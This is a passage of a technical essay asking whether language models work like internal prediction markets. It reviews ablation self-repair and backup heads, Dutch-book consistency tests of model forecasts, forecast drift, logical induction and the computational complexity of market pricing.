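If a large buyer leaves a market, the price falls, and other traders may buy because the contract now looks cheap. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention layer at a time.

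After an ablation, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the model's top answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered that answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that networks learn to compensate this way from dropout, but this model was trained without dropout.

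Rushing and Nanda found the same effect, which they call self-repair, when they ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the network more than made up for the missing head.

Some of this repair is a side effect of normalization, since removing one component usually makes the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The clearest case was a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The network partly made up for its removal even though there was no later component to respond.

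However, normalization can't explain all of the recovery. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits of the lead. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 and increased support from other components contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

McDougall and colleagues studied where the rest comes from on the same kind of task in GPT-2 small. They ablated the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. The two suppressing heads then had less to suppress, which accounted for 39 percent of the repair by later heads. Other later heads, called backup heads, normally attend less to a name that earlier heads have copied. When the earlier heads were ablated, the backup heads attended to the name more and copied it themselves.

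Backup heads look the most like traders filling a gap, because they respond to what other components have already contributed. Rushing and Nanda offer a simpler explanation. The residual stream may hold a provisional forecast, with each layer acting to reduce the remaining error. If an earlier head doesn't perform a task, the next head capable of it does. One shared loss could produce this behavior, and a backup head, unlike a trader, gains nothing when a competing head is removed.

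### A response that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation does not recruit new components at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of just removing this signal, the researchers varied its strength, λ. The normal signal is λ = 1, a neutral signal is λ = 0, and the signal for the opposite verdict is λ = −1. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict. Most followed a straight line:

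support = own + γ × λ,

where "own" is the component's support when the signal is neutral and γ is its response to the signal.

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component's support is −2 in the normal network, 1 when the signal is neutral and 4 when it is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases. Its support rises from −2 to 1 because ablation removes the verdict it was opposing. Someone who compared only those two cases might conclude that the component had switched on to help.

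Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal. γ was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the support at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 percent of the component's range. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases checked. The evidence for straight lines covers only signals between the normal and reversed levels, beyond which the response leveled off.

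A counterweight's line has the same form as a trader's demand. For a question with two answers, the holdings of a trader with exponential utility satisfy

contracts on rain − contracts on no rain = logit of belief − logit of price.

A trader who puts the chance of rain at 0.8 holds 1.39 more contracts on rain than on no rain when the price is 0.50. When the price is 0.90, the trader holds 0.81 fewer contracts on rain than on no rain, which is a bet against rain. Demand falls linearly as the logit of the price rises. In a counterweight, "own" corresponds to the trader's belief, and γ determines how strongly the component reacts.

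This is closer to trading than a fixed contribution to the logits, but the counterweight responds only to the signal from one or two earlier neurons, which is just part of the model's forecast. Another 16 components had a positive γ and added support as the signal grew stronger, whereas a trader with a fixed belief buys less as the price rises. The match is also with exponential traders, whose wealth doesn't affect their bets, so it does not help with the budget test. This kind of correction also occurs outside markets, as in a thermostat, and training under one loss could produce it.

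The straight-line rule also affects how to interpret searches for hidden backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for heads whose contributions grow after the main heads are removed. This growth correlated positively with the heads' measured share of the repair in 11 of 12 tests, so it is useful for finding the heads involved. But a counterweight's contribution would grow in the same way, so growth alone does not show that a head was a backup held in reserve.

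It is unclear how self-repair changes with scale. Gupta and colleagues compared models after removing 0.5 logits of support for the right name. The Pythia model with 410 million weights made up for the whole loss, but in the one with 12 billion weights, about 0.38 logits of the loss remained. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite trend for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text. Removing the five main ones reduced this ability by up to 63.7 percent in some models but by only 3.6 percent in GPT-2-large. In Pythia-2.8B, the ability almost disappeared only when the researchers removed 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. A function spread across nearly half the heads is difficult to assign to a few traders with separate positions.

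### Whether the parts can be separated

A market has identifiable traders, but a network's functions may share weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, which means that many signals must overlap as they pass through it.

Anthropic's 2026 note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The researchers calculated about 331 million "virtual weights", which are the direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and logits. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect on the model's output raised the loss by only 0.01. Even so, the helpful virtual weights appeared to outnumber the model's own weights, so many of them must depend on the same underlying weights.

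For example, the model correctly completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token and its position most strongly favors "Mrs", the path through attention favors "ely", and the path through the feed-forward layer favors "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores to get the logits. Three forecasters in a logarithmic pool could reach the right answer in the same way if each had it as a second choice.

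The connections behind these scores look less like a market. The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this connection has on the forecast makes it worse. A trader who kept buying "utions" after "IN" would eventually run out of money. The network can tolerate the error because other paths outweigh it. Some errors of this kind are hard to avoid when so many connections are compressed into a small residual stream.

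Other recent research suggests that individual neurons are easier to separate than these results might imply. Many researchers had used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a model's activity into simpler features. "Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis" (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as those features. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

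These findings are compatible with interference, because neurons with clear functions can still have unhelpful connections to each other. The findings also make it easier to find out what a component does, which is the first step in the forecast test. But a neuron with one clear function may not make a forecast. For example, a neuron might activate on French text and raise the logits of French words. Its activation measures how well the text matches a pattern, and the same addition to the logits is compatible with many forecasts.

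A neuron with a clear label can play a different role from the one the label suggests. Ahmad and colleagues chose their components because each one strongly promoted or suppressed words for "true" or "false", but many of them worked against the correct verdict in the normal network.

A clean neuron also doesn't gain or lose influence based on its results once training ends. If the French neuron promotes the wrong words a thousand times, it will respond just as strongly the next time the same pattern appears.

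## Tests of whether model forecasts can be exploited

One sign of a well-functioning market is that no combination of bets guarantees a profit. Researchers can check a language model's forecasts for this property without looking inside the network. They ask the model for the probabilities of logically related events, treat its answers as prices, and search for a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The check doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it works even for events that are years away.

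Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.6 in one answer and the chance of no rain at 0.5 in another. A bettor sells one contract on each outcome at those prices and receives 1.10. Exactly one contract pays out, so the bettor pays 1 and keeps 0.10 whether or not it rains.

### Ten logical relations

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) reports such tests on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The researchers collected questions from forecasting sites and news articles about events after the models' training data ended. They then used a language model to build groups of questions with a known logical relation, and had the eight models answer each question separately.

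They measured a violation as the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against an imagined automated market maker that opens with the model's answers as its prices and follows the softmax pricing rule. With prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the trader does best by selling about a fifth of a contract on each event, which lowers the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45. The prices then sum to 1, and the trader has made 0.010 whether or not it rains. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.10 away from summing to 1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057, because errors near 0 and 1 count for more under this measure.

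Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check.

| Relation | Rule for consistent forecasts | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
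| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 48% |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Two conditionals | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

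The model did better on the "consequence" and "and" rules, which allow a range of answers, than on most rules that require an exact match. Its failure rate on negation is surprisingly high for such a simple rule.

More consistent models tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation between the overall arbitrage measure and the Brier score was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for questions from the news. The conditional check had the strongest correlation on the forecasting-site questions, at 0.92. The correlation for negation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Part of the relationship is probably due to more capable models being better at both tasks.

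Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting the forecasts by arbitrage. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a set of related questions, then replaced its answer with the price that would remain after arbitrage. Some versions repeated this up to four times. The corrected forecasts became more consistent on the relations the program used, but did not reliably improve on other relations or become more accurate.

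The arbitrageur's limited information helps explain this. In the rain example, the correction improves the combined logarithmic score of the two forecasts by 0.010 whether or not it rains. But it doesn't show which of the two answers was further from the truth, so the corrected forecast for rain may be worse than the original. A real market also needs traders who know something about the weather.

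### Results for newer models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and estimated the probability that the next return would fall in one of four ranges, or in one of the combinations of two or three ranges. This gives 14 events, and the models estimated each one in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities. The rain example gives 0.05 by this measure, since the bettor makes 0.10 on two contracts.

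The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a single event and its negation, these profits would correspond to answers that sum to about 1.004 and 1.40. Models with more consistent forecasts were again usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The result can also depend on how researchers read a forecast from the network. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of the two should sum to 1. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the sum was off by 0.122 on average. When the researchers calculated them from the logits of "yes" and "no", it was off by 0.293, and in 196 of 480 cases the logits favored "no" for both a statement and its negation. The probabilities closer to the network's internal calculation were therefore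 easier to exploit. For Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities, the sum was off by 0.064. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-5 passed the negation check almost perfectly.

Violations have shrunk in some newer models, at least on simple relations, but remain large in other recent models. The average profit from exploiting GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts is about one twenty-fifth of what Paleka and colleagues' threshold example would give on the same scale. This comparison is rough because the questions differ and a model can base its stock forecasts on the returns it is shown.

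Consistency also depends on whether a model sees the related questions together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasts. When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half the sets allowed a guaranteed profit for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in one dialogue, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one set allowed a guaranteed profit for Gemma 4 31B.

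Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect in GPT-OSS-120B, whose violations nearly vanished when it forecast all 14 events in one answer. Asking about an event together with its negation also helped, but pairing more loosely related events made the forecasts less consistent. Irrelevant remarks could reduce consistency much more. In separate sessions, even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent made the violations significantly larger.

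### Forecasts that drift

Traders can also exploit a predictable price rise by buying now and selling later, so a well-functioning market should leave no predictable price changes. Mathematicians call such a sequence of prices a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the current one.

In Ana and Ben's market of Kelly bettors, the expected next price equals the current price. The price for rain moved from 0.60 to 0.70 after rain or 0.45 after a dry day, so at the market's own probabilities the expected next price is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60. A Bayesian reasoner would also pass this test, as would an average that never changes, so the test cannot distinguish the market from either of them.

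Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the idea to models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They showed a model a series of random draws, such as coin flips, and had it continue the series by drawing from its own forecasts. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian's forecast should stay the same on average.

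After 50 real flips, most models stayed close to Bayesian behavior over 25 invented flips. GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more common over 100 invented flips. Every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly when the data were numbers from a bell curve. Small errors can accumulate over a long series. A model with a 1 percent chance of an error at each step has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the series short and compared the results with a simulated Bayesian's.

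Later research found that some of this drift is temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Further training to make the early forecasts match the later ones greatly reduced the drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, but did not always bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

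Written reasoning can also drift in a predictable direction. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to rate how strongly each step of an argument supported a claim. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of instruction on three kinds of question. In 51 of the 54 combinations, the models tended to move further toward the side they already favored. For GPT-4o on debate-forum questions, with no special instructions, the slope of the change in rating against the current rating was 0.067 per step. If the ratings were prices, a trader who bought a claim rated 0.9 and sold one rated 0.1 would therefore gain about 0.067 × 0.8 = 0.054 per step on average. On forecasting questions, stronger drift was associated with less accurate forecasts.

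Newer reasoning models do much better when the problem is fully specified. Filbry and colleagues gave models the starting probabilities of eight fictional proteins and the exact properties of several experiments, then asked for updated probabilities after each result. The models' answers soon diverged from Bayes' rule without written reasoning, but were almost exact with it on the simpler version of the task, and most of the remaining errors were in arithmetic. The models wrote out Bayes' rule and applied it, which does not require a market of competing subpredictors inside the network.

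### Contradictions as evidence about a market

A forecast that allows a guaranteed profit cannot be the price in a fully settled market, but real markets are not always fully settled. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) found arbitrage opportunities on the betting site Polymarket, both within single markets and between related ones.

Logical inductors, which are theoretical markets in logical statements, can also have inconsistent prices at any finite time. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that their prices become consistent in the limit. If a contradiction persisted forever, a trader could exploit it repeatedly and profit without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. Finding a single contradiction therefore does not rule out a market of this kind.

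A contradiction that never shrinks is harder to reconcile with a market of competing subpredictors. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95 percent of the time, so averaging the repetitions removed little of the inconsistency. A bettor could exploit the same error repeatedly, because a finished network's weights do not change when its forecasts lose bets. At most, such a network could resemble a market that stopped trading when training ended.

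Contradictions between separate chats are weaker evidence against a market inside a single chat than contradictions within that chat, because an arbitrageur has to see both prices and nothing in one chat can respond to an answer in another. When both questions are in the same chat, later computation can respond to the first answer. But a model that has just written 0.6 for rain can get 0.4 for no rain by subtraction, so greater consistency within a chat is weak evidence for internal trading.

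Market prices can contradict each other even when every trader is consistent. Suppose three parties contest an election, and Ana gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while Ben gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If a separate yes-or-no market for each party averages their logits, the prices are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. Anyone can buy all three contracts for 0.90 and collect 1 whichever party wins. Each market still passes the negation check, because negating a question only changes the sign of every logit. So this kind of pooling cannot explain o1-mini's failures on negation unless the individual traders also contradict themselves.

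Consistency would not be good evidence for a market either. A single reasoner with one set of probabilities is consistent, even if those probabilities are absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Training can also reward consistency directly, in which case backpropagation could remove contradictions without any traders. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on Dutch books.

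Finding smaller contradictions where many components bear on both questions would be more informative, because market prices also agree better where many traders are active. Existing results do not show this pattern. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, sets of events with closer logical links had larger violations, even when the number of events was the same. But each extra link also adds a rule that the answers can break, and Andrews and Sarkar did not examine the network's components.

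A proper test would compare pairs of questions that are equally familiar to the model and that it answers equally well, since components may be more numerous on topics common in the training text. Researchers could use ablation to find the components that affect both answers, then switch off those that seem to keep the answers consistent. If those components act as arbitrageurs, the two forecasts should become less consistent even if neither becomes less accurate on average. If they belong to a single predictor that both questions rely on, accuracy should usually fall as well. The researchers would need to elicit the second forecast without showing the model its first answer, so that it could not derive the second from the first by subtraction.

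## How much computation an idealized market needs

An idealized market has a very large or infinite set of traders, and its prices fully settle at every step. For the markets in the strongest theorems, calculating those prices takes far more computation than any computer could do, but some simpler markets need less computation than a neural network uses to predict one token.

### The logical induction algorithm

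In the market in *Logical Induction*, traders buy and sell contracts on logical statements, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Each day, a separate program adds some statements to a list of proven ones. A trader is a program that takes the day number n and produces a formula for how many contracts to buy or sell at each possible set of prices. A trader runs in polynomial time if it never needs more steps on day n than some fixed polynomial, such as n³ + 10.

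Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, so their contracts never pay out, and the definition of exploitation needs a way to value them. A "world" assigns true or false to every statement and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It is possible on day n if it makes every statement proven by then true. A trader's holdings have a definite value in each world. The trader exploits the market if the set

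{value in W of all trades up to day n, for every day n and every world W possible on day n}

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 0.50 dollars, and a trader buys one contract a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the lowest net value of the trader's holdings is −4.50 dollars, on day 9. On day 10 the statement becomes true in every possible world, so the net value rises to 5 dollars, and it grows by 0.50 dollars every day after that. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose it pays 5 dollars for 10 contracts on A at 0.20 and 10 on B at 0.30. Once "A or B" is proven, those contracts are worth at least 10 dollars in every possible world.

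The algorithm that produces a logical inductor has four steps.

1. It lists every pair of a computer program and a polynomial time limit, and stops each program when its time runs out. The list includes every polynomial-time trader. Only the first n traders take part on day n.
2. It gives each trader a budget. More precisely, it runs copies of trader k with budgets of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget in any possible world.
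3. It adds up the copies' demands to form one combined trader. The copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b), so traders later in the list count for less.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

Suitable prices always exist because a trader's demand must change continuously with the price. If a trader could buy at every price below 0.50 and sell at every price from 0.50 up, there would be no price at which it neither buys nor sells. Continuous demand guarantees such a price between those at which the trader buys and those at which it sells. For many statements at once, the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem is applied to a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, within the range from 0 to 1. It guarantees a list of prices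 that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only contracts that cost 1 and sells only contracts that cost 0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit.

The combined trader's gains over all days therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, and the weighted losses of all the copies can't exceed 2 dollars. So the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which means no trader's gains are unlimited.

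For the 100th trader, with a budget of 1 dollar, that limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. A trader that earned a dollar a day would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach it. One that reinvested its winnings would reach it after doubling its money about 103 times, but the market could keep losing money to it until then.

### Running time and the missing deadline

*Logical Induction* calls the algorithm's running time "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. But the steps can still require a lot of computation. If the traders bet on 30 unrelated statements, the algorithm has to check up to 2³⁰ combinations of true and false, both to enforce budgets and to test each list of prices. It finds the prices by trying one list after another, and even if prices were limited to whole cents, there would be about 10⁶⁰ possible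 lists.

Useful traders may also join very late. If the algorithm lists programs from shortest to longest, a 1,000-bit program comes after roughly 10³⁰¹ shorter ones and can't trade until about that many days have passed. The paper describes the algorithm as a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

A better algorithm could save much of this work, but it could not provide a general deadline for prices to converge. The price of every provable statement approaches 1, and a deadline would be a day after which the price must be above, say, 0.99 if the statement is provable. The paper proves that no computer program can calculate such deadlines for every statement and every level of precision.

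The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate the deadlines. We could then test whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the statement's price misses a deadline. If the statement is provable, we eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price stays below some number less than 1, so it eventually misses a deadline for a high enough level of precision. One of the two searches would always end, so we could decide whether any given statement is provable. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for a theory rich enough to describe computer programs.

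This result applies to every logical inductor over such a theory, however efficient. The other main guarantees, such as consistency between prices, also hold in the limit and guarantee little about any particular day. Prices are faster to compute if the market is protected against fewer traders, for example only those that need at most about n² steps, but slower, cleverer traders can then exploit them more easily.

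### Pricing combinations of events

Even an ordinary prediction market, which does not have to cover all of logic, can require a lot of computation when people bet on combinations of events. Thirty yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) joint outcomes, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) studied the automated market maker whose prices follow the softmax formula. Each joint outcome has a weight of exp(q/b), where q now counts every contract that would pay in that outcome. The price of a bet is the combined weight of the outcomes in which it pays, divided by the total weight of all outcomes.

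Rain and wind have four joint outcomes, each with a starting weight of 1. If someone buys b × ln 3 contracts on "rain or wind", the weight of each of the three outcomes with rain or wind rises to 3. The price of "rain or wind" is then 0.90, and the price of rain has risen from 0.50 to 0.60. A combined market is attractive because it keeps related prices consistent, but calculating those prices directly requires adding up a number for every joint outcome.

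Chen and colleagues prove that exact pricing is #P-hard, even if every bet is on a pair of events joined by "or", such as "rain or no wind". NP contains questions whose yes answers are easy to check, such as whether some combination of events satisfies a list of conditions. #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many combinations satisfy the list. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in #P, and therefore for every problem in NP.

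The proof uses the market to count the outcomes that satisfy every condition in a list. The list has k conditions on N events, each of the form "this or that". For each condition, a trader buys b × ln(2^N) contracts, which multiplies the weight of every outcome that satisfies the condition by 2^N. An outcome that satisfies all k conditions ends with a weight of 2^(kN). If there is at least one such outcome, all the other outcomes together weigh less than 2^(kN). Dividing the total weight by 2^(kN) and rounding down therefore gives the count.

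With two events, each purchase multiplies the weights of the outcomes that satisfy its condition by 4. If every outcome starts with weight 1 and the conditions are "rain or wind" and "wind or no rain", the two outcomes with wind satisfy both conditions and end up with weight 16 each. The two without wind satisfy one condition each and end up with weight 4. The total is 40, and 40/16 = 2.5 rounds down to 2, the number of outcomes that satisfy both conditions. Anyone can work out the total from the prices. After the first purchase it is 13. The second purchase raises the price of its own contract by a factor of 1.3, from 9/13 to 36/40, so the new total is 4 × 13/1.3 = 40.

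Betting on horse races gives similar results. A race with 20 horses has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible finishing orders. Computing prices is hard even for bets that an auctioneer, who takes no risk and only pairs up willing traders, could match quickly.

| Bets allowed | Matching traders with each other | Exact softmax prices |
|---|---|---|
| A horse finishes in a given position | Polynomial time, if bets can be split | #P-hard |
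| One horse beats another | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Logical combinations of yes-or-no events | co-NP-complete, if bets can be split | #P-hard, even for pairs of events |

A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as confirming that a list of conditions has no solution at all.

The pricing theorems assume that the market maker must give exact prices, that traders may already have bought any amounts of the permitted contracts, and that the method must work in every case as the number of events or horses grows. They leave open whether good approximations exist, or methods that work well on the usual cases. Chen and colleagues give an approximation for bets on finishing positions that stores one number for each horse and position, or 400 numbers for 20 horses. After each trade, it adjusts this table until every row and column again sums to 1, and the market maker's possible loss stays limited.

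### Finding an equilibrium

A market maker's prices come from a formula, though it may involve a long sum, while a formula for general equilibrium prices may not exist. In a general equilibrium model, traders arrive with goods, sell them at the going prices and buy the best bundle they can afford. The task is to find prices at which demand does not exceed supply for any good.

Economists proved in the 1950s that equilibrium prices exist under broad conditions, using the same kind of fixed-point theorem as the logical induction algorithm, but the proof does not provide a fast way to find them. Computer scientists describe the difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. These problems can be pictured as finding a dead end in an enormous maze where every room has at most one door in and one door out, and a short program gives the room behind any door. A path that starts in a room with only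 a door out can't return to an earlier room, because that room would need an extra door in, so the path must end somewhere. But if n binary digits are needed to number the rooms, the path may pass through almost 2ⁿ of them. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a fast way to find a dead end in every such maze.

In 2009, Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding equilibrium prices is PPAD-hard even for traders with fairly simple tastes. In their theorem, the value of a bundle to a trader is the sum of a separate value for each good, and the graph of each value is made of straight segments that get flatter as the amount increases. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no method can find even a close approximation to an equilibrium in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the market and the precision required.

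The theorem does not directly cover prediction markets. Its traders add up a separate value for each good, and they can value each good in a completely different way. A trader who maximizes expected utility also adds up a separate value for each outcome, but each value is the same utility function multiplied by that outcome's probability. PPAD-hardness is also weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because PPAD problems can all be solved in polynomial time if P = NP, and might be even if P and NP differ.

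### Complexity theory after October 2026

Until recently, many estimates of how long hard problems take to solve relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, with conditions such as "A or B or not C". According to ETH, for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case to solve 3-SAT with n variables.

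OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH in October 2026. The exponent in OpenAI's running time is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Both companies' methods also count solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) does so for conditions with three parts, and OpenAI's method works for any fixed number of parts, including the two-part conditions that Chen and colleagues used. This does not make their markets quick to price, because their proof shows how to use prices to count solutions but not the reverse. The proof also doesn't assume ETH, so exact pricing remains #P-hard. The refutation of ETH only removes one argument that exact pricing must take fully exponential time.

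Lance Fortnow, a coauthor of the pricing theorems, explains the limits of the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new method gives no improvement for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The consequences that researchers derived from ETH have lost their proof, but they may still be true. For example, in 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used ETH to argue that, in two-player games, finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes more than polynomial time. That conclusion now needs another argument. The PPAD-hardness of equilibrium prices is unaffected.

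The refutation has no practical effect on market prices either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is too many for any computer to store.

A later result strengthens the case that exact horse-race pricing is hard. The total weight of all finishing orders is the permanent of a table of numbers. To calculate a permanent, one multiplies together one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and adds up the products for every possible choice. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof, released in November, that no method restricted to addition and multiplication can calculate permanents in a polynomial number of steps. Ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, and it is still unknown whether they can solve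 #P problems in polynomial time.

Whether P equals NP is also an open question, and a proof that they differ would concern only the hardest cases. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing programs and neural networks solve the cases people care about.

### Markets that are cheap to run

Market prices take little computation to find when there are few enough outcomes to list. With Kelly bettors, each price is a weighted average, so N traders and K outcomes need about N × K multiplications. More generally, if all traders start with cash and have isoelastic utility, a standard optimization method finds the prices in polynomial time. Limiting the number of goods also makes general equilibrium prices easier to compute. In 2008, Nikhil Devanur and Ravi Kannan gave polynomial-time methods for traders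 with piecewise-linear utility functions, covering markets with a fixed number of goods and some markets with a fixed number of traders.

A huge number of outcomes can be manageable if each bet involves only neighboring events. Suppose 30 events stand in a row and people can bet only on combinations of neighbors. A program can move along the row and keep two totals, one for the outcomes in which the latest event happens and one for those in which it does not. Each of the 29 steps takes four multiplications, so the program needs 116 in total instead of a sum over about a billion outcomes. The method fails when any two events can appear in the same bet, because two totals no longer hold enough information.

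Knockout tournaments have a similar structure, because a team's next opponent can come only from the neighboring part of the draw. *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations* (2008) cites a polynomial-time method for pricing bets on how far each team will advance. Robin Hanson's alternative is to run separate market makers for overlapping groups of events and let arbitrageurs make their prices consistent. This takes less computation than one exact market, but the prices can contradict each other until arbitrageurs trade.

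Local dependence also makes equilibria in games easier to compute. In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, Lu (2026) studied whether every player can settle on one option so that nobody gains by switching alone, in games where each player's payoff depends on only a few others. The amount of computation depends mainly on the "width" of the network of players, a measure of how tangled it is, which is 1 for a simple tree. With two options per player, three neighbors each and a width of 5, the main factor in the computation is 2²⁰, or about a million, for the standard method and 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, for Lu's. These are games rather than markets, but the saving comes from local dependence, as it does in the row of events.

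Some markets can reach equilibrium through a simple adjustment process, in which the price of anything in excess demand rises and the price of anything in excess supply falls. In the market where Ana has 60 dollars and Ben has 40, demand for rain contracts exceeds supply by 40 at a price of 0.50. If the price rises by 0.001 for each excess contract, it moves to 0.54, then 0.564, then 0.579, and approaches the equilibrium of 0.60.

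With many goods, this process converges if the goods are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never reduces the demand for another. It can fail when people want goods together, like left and right shoes. In an example Herbert Scarf gave in 1960, there are three goods and three traders, and each trader owns a different good and wants it only together with an equal amount of one other. At equilibrium all three goods have the same price, but unless the prices start there, they circle around the equilibrium forever.

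### The cost of one forward pass

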